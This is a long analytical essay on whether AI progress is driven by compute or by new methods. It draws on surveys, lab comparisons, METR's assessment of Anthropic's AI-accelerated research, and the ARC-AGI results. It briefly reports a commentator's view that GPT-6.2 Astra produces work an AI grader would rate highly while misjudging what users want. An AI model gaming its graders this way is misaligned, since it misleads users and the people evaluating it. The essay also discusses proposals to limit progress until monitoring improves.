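The typical respondent thus expected progress to be less than proportional to people and money, but still expected researchers to matter more than they do in the economists' model. In that model, with a return of 1 and efficiency tripling every year, a field with half the effort throughout would be at most eight months behind after ten years, a loss of about 6%. The median answer was a loss of 25%, or two and a half years.

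The hardware answer, a 60% loss of progress, is oddly high. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is 54% of a 20-fold fall, so even if cheaper hardware had caused all the progress, we would expect the smaller fall to reduce it by only about 46%. A 60% loss makes sense if cheaper hardware also made other inputs more productive, for instance by letting researchers test more ideas. People may also have misread the question.

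Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suspected that some did, because so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% when they repeated the questions with a larger group in 2023. Hardware again ranked first, and researcher effort and algorithms ranked last. But opinions varied widely, and the averages for the five inputs were close, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of progress.

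*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) defends roughly that view, using a very simple economic model in which Moore's law is the primary driver of AI research output. The model also implies that devoting a rising share of the world's computing to AI can't make up for slower hardware progress indefinitely, because that share can't pass 100%.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an older survey, asked about the more extreme case of unlimited compute. Just over half of participants (51.2%) thought it would at least double the rate of AI progress, so almost half expected less than a doubling. They answered before large language models had shown what scale could do, and some would surely answer differently now. Still, the result is striking because the participants' own experiments were usually short of chips, and it fits with the 2009 AGI researchers' doubts about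 what more money would achieve.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories

Rival companies offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If spending set the pace, the biggest spenders should lead.

Meta and xAI spent heavily without leading. Most of the models Anthropic trained in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4, but they came a year later, and a year of better methods could account for much or all of the difference in compute.

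US export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, yet by late 2026 their best models were only months behind the American leaders. Training DeepSeek-V3 took one-eleventh as many chip-hours as training Llama 3.1-405B, a saving that should be worth almost a year of progress, based on the first section's worked example.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a follower makes up by other means. A laboratory that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about eleven months if its methods are equally good. If it trails by only six months, its models perform as if it had about 3.5 times less compute than the leader (12^0.5) rather than ten times less, so it has made up a factor of nearly three.

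The most obvious explanation is that followers learn from the leaders. A follower can read their papers, hire people who know what worked, and train on the output of stronger models. Just knowing that a method succeeded saves a lot of compute on experiments. In the economists' formula, each laboratory builds on a partly shared stock of ideas, so its own budget is a poor measure of the research behind its models. Erdil and colleagues found the same problem with Stockfish.

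Copying can't fully explain DeepSeek's success, because Meta and xAI could copy too and had far more chips. The quality of a team and its decisions must matter a lot. If labour and compute are complements, a company that buys chips faster than it can assemble a good research group will also get little from those chips. Scarcity may also have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but Chinese developers that had equally few chips and fell far behind get much less attention.

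Timing could make the followers look better than they are, or the big spenders look worse. Companies order compute far in advance, so some of what Meta and xAI bought may not improve their models until later. Comparing released models also leaves out any better ones the leaders haven't released.

None of this shows how fast the leading companies would progress with smaller budgets. If followers rely partly on the leaders' discoveries, cutting the leaders' compute would slow everyone, and the gap between leaders and followers might hardly change. Export controls have provided a test of how losing chips affects followers, but there has been no such test for the leaders.

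## Have the leading laboratories' recent gains come from more compute?

Two models OpenAI released in 2025 provide a partial test of whether recent gains come from more compute. In February it released GPT-4.5, which came from a very large pretraining run, and many people found it disappointing. In August it released GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute and was much more capable.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

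Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If OpenAI had kept to that pattern, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 did.

GPT-4.5's huge training run produced some gains in ability, but other methods produced larger ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, 11 points more than GPT-4, which is two years older. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released two months before GPT-4.5, scores 142, and GPT-5 scores 150. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Across all the tests in the index, GPT-4.5 scores three points higher than that Claude model, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

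Some headlines had already declared scaling dead. Transformer gives two less drastic explanations. One is that OpenAI was short of chips. You estimates that it had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. You says this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The other explanation is that to release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company must expand its computing capacity tenfold every year, which no laboratory has managed for long.

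The other explanation is that researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. Reinforcement learning was still cheap to expand, while the next step up in pretraining was enormously expensive. OpenAI could therefore make a better model with a smaller pretraining run, even if larger runs still helped. GPT-5 is strong evidence against the view that pretraining compute alone determines how fast models improve, but much weaker evidence about compute in general, because OpenAI's total supply of chips was growing quickly throughout.

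### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI dates the break in its index to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

To check that these results did not depend on one chart, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data sets and tested how well each predicted the later part. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions on three of the four. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain.

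The exception was WeirdML, a test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. This may be because laboratories have not trained models much for such conditions. However, the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

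Over the same few months, laboratories expanded reinforcement learning, used more inference compute on each question, and taught models to write out their reasoning. The available scores don't show how much each change contributed. All three use compute outside pretraining. The speed-up came while laboratories were putting their chips to these new uses, without a matching jump in how fast their largest training runs were growing.

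If the new uses of compute caused the speed-up, it should fade once they take up a large part of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. At least at Anthropic, progress sped up in 2026 instead.

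### Pretraining loss and what it misses

Laboratories rarely publish their pretraining losses, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could monitor AI better. OpenAI measures the loss on parts of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 later began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

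Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The table's figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
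|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

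That is good evidence that better pretraining did not drive these gains. It does not show that the gains came without more compute, because loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. Ord calculated that OpenAI's reasoning models needed thousands of times more reinforcement learning compute to make their gains in mathematics. They also use more inference compute whenever they reason at length.

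Total training compute is more informative. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic's models improved enormously between early 2025 and late 2026, yet most of its 2026 models still used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

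Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible if a laboratory needs a lot of compute to find a method that then takes little compute to use. A count of the operations in a released model's training run leaves out all the failed experiments that made it possible to train the model with so little compute. Kaplan was also arguing against using loss as the basis for an industry limit, and gains from reinforcement learning were central to that argument. But the training figures are specific, and nobody outside Anthropic is in a better position to know them.

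### OpenAI returned to pretraining in 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models also show that pretraining could still produce gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. The loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

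OpenAI's loss on computer code fell from about 0.90 to 0.76, or roughly 16%. Under the 2020 scaling law, with compute growing 4x a year and no change in methods, loss falls by only about 7% a year, and a 16% fall would take about 30 times the compute. OpenAI's stock of chips had grown 17-fold in the two years before 2026 while its pretraining runs stayed modest, so a delayed increase in the size of those runs could explain a good part of the fall. This calculation is rough because the 2020 law came from ordinary web text, not code.

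Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI doing the research. He does not divide the credit between research and compute. He does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss per token.

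OpenAI's experience is the best recent support for the claim that more compute produces important new abilities. With its supply of chips growing rapidly, OpenAI went back to large-scale pretraining, and its models soon began solving famous problems in mathematics. But some of this progress came from catching up. If OpenAI had held back its pretraining for two years, its return would make progress look faster in 2026 even if compute and methods had improved steadily throughout.

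### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a single laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress there had sped up and why. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the cost of running AI agents. According to Zvi, they also interviewed about 15 key employees.

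METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Public models alone would have shown a weaker acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026.

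METR and Epoch AI both report a 1.9x speed-up, but they measured different events. Epoch AI compared the best models from all companies before and after April 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, so its slower period already included the arrival of reasoning models. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Multiplying the two figures to conclude that Anthropic now moves 3.6 times as fast as the field did in 2023 could therefore overstate its pace.

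METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the first section's worked example, compute would have had to grow 48x a year to double the pace by itself, and nothing known about Anthropic's chips suggests growth near that rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

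In the worked example, compute adds 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and better methods add 0.48. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast with compute growing as before, better methods would have to add 1.45 orders of magnitude a year, three times as much. Efficiency would then improve 28x a year instead of 3x. In the economists' formula, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes three times the research effort if doubling the researchers doubles progress (λ = 1), and nine times if λ is 1/2.

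Anthropic's employees report gains of that size or larger. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

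Human researchers made some of the big advances. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that performed well above the company's earlier trend, it credited the gains it could identify to people working without significant help from AI. It had interviewed those involved but would not publish the details. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic also increased training compute, and quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that pretraining in particular had grown or improved. METR similarly thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the gains of late 2025, with AI's share growing afterwards.

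### How far to trust the assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. The concern is reasonable, but without those details outsiders can't test the most important claim for the question of compute, because they can't see how much of Anthropic's compute went to agents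 and experiments or how quickly those amounts grew.

There are still reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on compute, but they changed their minds after seeing the data. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged that Anthropic's public account had understated the acceleration, and thought that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

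A bigger worry is that the index may not measure the right thing, because its tasks have verifiable answers, and reinforcement learning improves such tasks most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research work is messier, and models complete much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than popular forecasts had implied.

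Naam's comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less of it than OpenAI. It also concerns the use of models, while METR measured how quickly they improve. Still, if benchmark scores grow faster than useful work, a doubled pace on the index could mean a smaller gain in the abilities that would count as AGI. METR also allows for the opposite error, because growth in the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

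### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's research and development from end to end, but was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

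Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the laboratory credited to more compute and more organisational investment. This is about as close as any leading laboratory has come to saying that extra resources produced an unusually good model. The first section distinguished the level of capability from its rate of growth, and a one-off increase in compute should raise one model above the trend without making the trend steeper. A single model's score isn't enough to tell whether Argon was a one-off rise or the start of a steeper trend.

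Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts may be true. AI could have helped greatly with particular parts of the work, such as writing code or tuning chips, while other steps kept the whole process from speeding up. The laboratory may also have started using AI more intensively after it gathered the data for the October findings. But a company has more reason to be cautious in a safety report than in an interview about its successes, so neither account is conclusive.

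Google has its own chips and a very large budget, so if compute were enough to accelerate progress, Google DeepMind should have shown the acceleration at least as clearly as Anthropic. Its trend was steady, which suggests that the pace depends less on the amount of compute than on how a laboratory uses it. However, the two companies measured progress with different indexes and over different periods.

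### Compute for AI researchers

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the inference compute that research agents run on or the compute that their experiments use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's agents now run code and hand over hours of work to other agents. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

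If AI use caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, chips may therefore have contributed a great deal to it in ways that the figures for training compute don't include. A laboratory can get more research out of AI by running more agents, which takes more compute; by using a more capable model, which takes more training compute or better methods; or by making each agent cheaper to run, which takes better software and chips. METR's 80% figure covers all three together.

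Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 research agents. It could run 2,000 either by renting enough chips to double its supply or by finding a way to run each agent on half the computing power. Both would add the same amount of research, but only the rented chips count as growth in resources. Outsiders would need the record of Anthropic's spending on agents over time to tell how much added chips and greater efficiency each contributed there, and METR saw that record but the public did not.

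Some of the increase can also come from reassigning chips that a laboratory already has. If agents use 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to one news report, the company could add a great deal of research labour by doubling their share to 24%, and everything else would still have 86% as much compute as before. But the agents' share could grow only about eightfold before it took all the research compute and left none for experiments. After that, the number of agents could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips and the agents' efficiency allowed. The speed-up from AI research may therefore resemble the one from reinforcement learning, with a burst of progress while a new use of compute expands from a small base.

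Better models could sustain the burst longer than reinforcement learning did, because improved research agents help build their successors. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR is not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

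Compute for experiments is the most likely of these to become a problem. Pachocki expects that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics. He notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but also that its researchers have missed simple insights for years. An AI needs only inference compute to find a mathematical proof, and another computer can check the proof with little compute, but testing a new training method requires training models with it, sometimes large ones.

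An AI that proposed a hundred times as many good ideas would leave a laboratory short of chips to test them, unless it also became much better at choosing which ideas to test. A laboratory could measure whether progress is limited more by compute for experiments than by compute for agents. It could hold the model fixed, double some teams' compute for agents, give other teams the same extra compute for experiments, and compare the results. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next pretraining run will provide little evidence on this question, because the company's smaller experiments continue.

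## Does AGI need ideas that more compute and money will not bring?

Faster progress brings AGI closer only if present methods can reach it. Many AI researchers doubt they can, and a few of the best known have left large companies to try other approaches.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

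AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them at universities, but they could skip topics. A little over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about AI with a physical body. If the response rate for the AGI questions was between those two, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have answered because they felt strongly.

The wording is also open to interpretation. In early 2025, laboratories had only recently begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A respondent who considered that a new idea could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* narrows the question to adding computing power and data to current models. That is close to the compute-only claim, which neither Altman nor Aschenbrenner makes.

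AAAI also asked what share of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as the Fifth Generation's programs were. About 62% of respondents said at least half.

### The case against scaling

Even if the scaling laws hold, there is a good argument that scaling alone may not produce AGI. Current methods make a model good at a subject by training it on a huge amount of text about it, or on thousands of exercises with checkable answers. More compute lets a developer cover more subjects more thoroughly. But jobs keep producing situations the model was not trained for, and people handle those by learning quickly from a few examples. If scaling adds skills without making the model a better learner, the model could improve indefinitely and still fail at unfamiliar work.

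Ilya Sutskever made roughly this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble an extreme version of the first student. They do very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

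He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and doubts that another 100 times the scale would transform everything. He now sees a return to research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

He takes human learning as evidence that a better way of learning exists. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but hardly for algebra or programming, and they learn those from far less data than a model needs. But he also says that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case part of what is missing would be compute.

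Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, thinks language models are limited by what they learn to predict. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." A language model predicts the next token. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions at that level, so it can ignore details that don't matter. He wants to pair it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, and that could use JEPA as a "world model" to try out actions before taking them. A robot using Meta's version moved objects it had never seen before on command, but so far this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

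The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued along these lines for longer than most. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. This was badly wrong as a forecast of the pace of progress. But he also asked when machines would show human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems, and that question is still at the centre of the dispute.

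François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a series of tests around how efficiently a system learns new skills. His ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a system that had mastered every existing profession through extensive practice would not count as AGI if it needed a million examples to learn a new one.

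### Learning from little data

The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. Every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid rise in the scores would be real progress towards AGI.

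The scores then rose very fast. Most testing used the foundation's standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. Some developers also ran their models with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
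| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Some of the rise comes from the scoring. The score for a level is the human player's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. A moderate gain in efficiency can therefore produce a large rise in the score. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a simpler comparison, in which the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

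A more serious doubt is that laboratories may have trained for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team credits Opus 5's gain to better reasoning. The article adds that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so the company could have rewarded it for exploring and finding rules in similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

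So models became much better at learning short games, but their general ability to learn unfamiliar things probably improved less than the scores imply. Both training methods and scale plausibly contributed. Reinforcement learning seems the most likely main cause of Opus 5's gain, although Anthropic has not explained it. OpenAI's pretraining was also improving steeply in the same year, and nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning.

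The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show more clearly what methods can do without scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main advance of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to a single puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91%, and that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public leaderboard.

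Symbolic methods have had a smaller success. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, it reached 32%. That supports the AAAI respondents who wanted a mixture of symbolic and neural methods. But Opus 5, a language model, scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra turned the games of ARC-AGI-3 into logical rules and its own shorthand. A neural network can apparently learn to reason with symbols without a built-in symbolic system.

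All these models had already trained on far more text than anyone could read, so they learn efficiently only in the last step. Driving shows how much training AI can still need for physical skills. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of simulated miles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its cars kept adding miles after they could drive and a teenager has already spent years observing the world.

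### Learning continually

A person who works somewhere for six months learns things that the training course didn't cover. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so the model can use what happens during a task, but its parameters don't change as a result.

By late 2026 developers had a partial substitute, which was to give the model a better record of its own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol got the lower of its two scores on the official test, which threw away the model's reasoning after every action. The score rose fivefold when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and nobody made them for the test. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition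 for work that gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

All of this came from better software around the model, without a larger model or new training. Whether such software is enough for AGI depends on the job. With good notes, a model can continue a project over several days, but notes are a poor replacement for the judgement an experienced nurse or editor builds up from thousands of cases, most of which she could not write down. Sutskever thinks developers should aim for something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can go and learn any job. The models of 2026 are nearly the opposite, since they know an enormous amount when they are released but retain little of what they learn afterwards.

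### Long-range planning and reliability

Launching a product in a new country means breaking the goal into steps, dividing those into smaller ones, and revising the plan when a step fails. Transformer judged in July 2026 that language models were getting better at such planning but were often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. They could already plan their way through games with no stated goal and, at Anthropic, through hours of research work. The gains came from reinforcement learning on longer tasks, more inference compute and software that lets agents keep track of their work, so both scale and method played a part. But Naam's data from inside OpenAI suggest that gains in messier everyday work have been slower.

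Reliability has improved least evenly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. The model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and it is good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the user reactions he collected were negative. This is one commentator's account of one model, though Sam Altman also said at the launch that OpenAI had more to do to make its new models nice to work with.

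Sutskever had offered an explanation a year earlier. Developers choose what to reward in reinforcement learning, and they take ideas from the tests they want their next model to do well on. The model becomes excellent at those tasks but somewhat narrow in its approach to others. If he is right, more training of the same kind will not fix the problem and could make it worse. Developers would need better rewards, or a method that helps a model apply what it learns on one task to others.

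### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics provides the best evidence that language models can do more than recombine what they have read. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. Neither proof could have been memorised, because nobody had written one before. Sceptics who expected present methods to fall short of original research were wrong about mathematics.

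These results also differ from Deep Blue's victory, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and plays unfamiliar games.

Mathematics is nevertheless unusually well suited to present methods. Its questions are precise, the relevant knowledge is written down, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a model can practise on an almost unlimited supply of problems and have its answers marked accurately. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team concluded that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The team's next test, due in early 2027, targets what it calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. It is fair to suspect that the standard is shifting. Everyone who applied known ideas to the Riemann hypothesis had failed to resolve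 it, so the boundary between applying ideas and inventing them may not be very clear.

The proofs don't show how a model would cope when the question is vague, the evidence is poor and no one can check the answer for years. Much intellectual work is like that, including choosing which problem to work on. The proofs also don't show whether a model can learn on the job. A human mathematician of that ability who could not remember last week's meetings, or tell what a colleague was asking for, would need a lot of help in most professions.

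### The replies

Defenders of scaling point out that models have gained abilities that critics had said were missing. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 80% in nine months. But scale only partly explains that rise. Models of early 2025 might never have achieved it, even with 100 times the pretraining compute. Reasoning training was a new idea, or at least a new use of an old one, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Chollet sees the recent successes as evidence of a fundamental change in strategy, towards systems that adapt while they work on a task. The record of 2024 to 2026 therefore fits the view that AGI needs more ideas, but it fits much less well with the view that those ideas will arrive slowly or must come from outside the large laboratories.

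A second reply is that finding ideas also takes compute. Sutskever partly agrees. He says that in the 1990s people had good ideas that they could not demonstrate on the computers they had, which supports the original claim about scarcity. He thinks compute is no longer the main constraint, because AlexNet used two graphics chips and the experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64. Many of the innovations on Barnett's list also needed few chips.

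Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and he asked how SSI would know which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI has enough compute to convince itself and others. Patel's argument is stronger, because without large test runs a small laboratory can have the right idea and be unable to tell it from the other 49.

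By the same reasoning, AI research agents could contribute a lot, since they could propose and test many more ideas. They would help most if the missing method is a variation on current methods. But if finding it requires giving up an assumption that the whole field shares, even a thousand agents trained on the field's papers might make the same assumption.

A company could also reach AGI by some definitions without filling these gaps. A system that starts with enough knowledge, keeps good records and can think for a long time may do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, even if it does not learn as they do. Such a system would not meet Chollet's definition, which requires learning as efficiently as humans do. Some of the disagreement about scaling is about how to define AGI.

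### Does basic research still go short?

Even after funding for AI grew, some researchers complained that new ideas were scarce and basic research was neglected. Chollet says that language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He says progress was faster in 2015, when about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his older remark that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years. Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the text that people most often cite in favour of scaling, but he too has complained that money for basic research is hard to get. Sutskever says the field now has more companies than ideas. In a comment on the AAAI survey, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticised the huge investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand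 what was going on.

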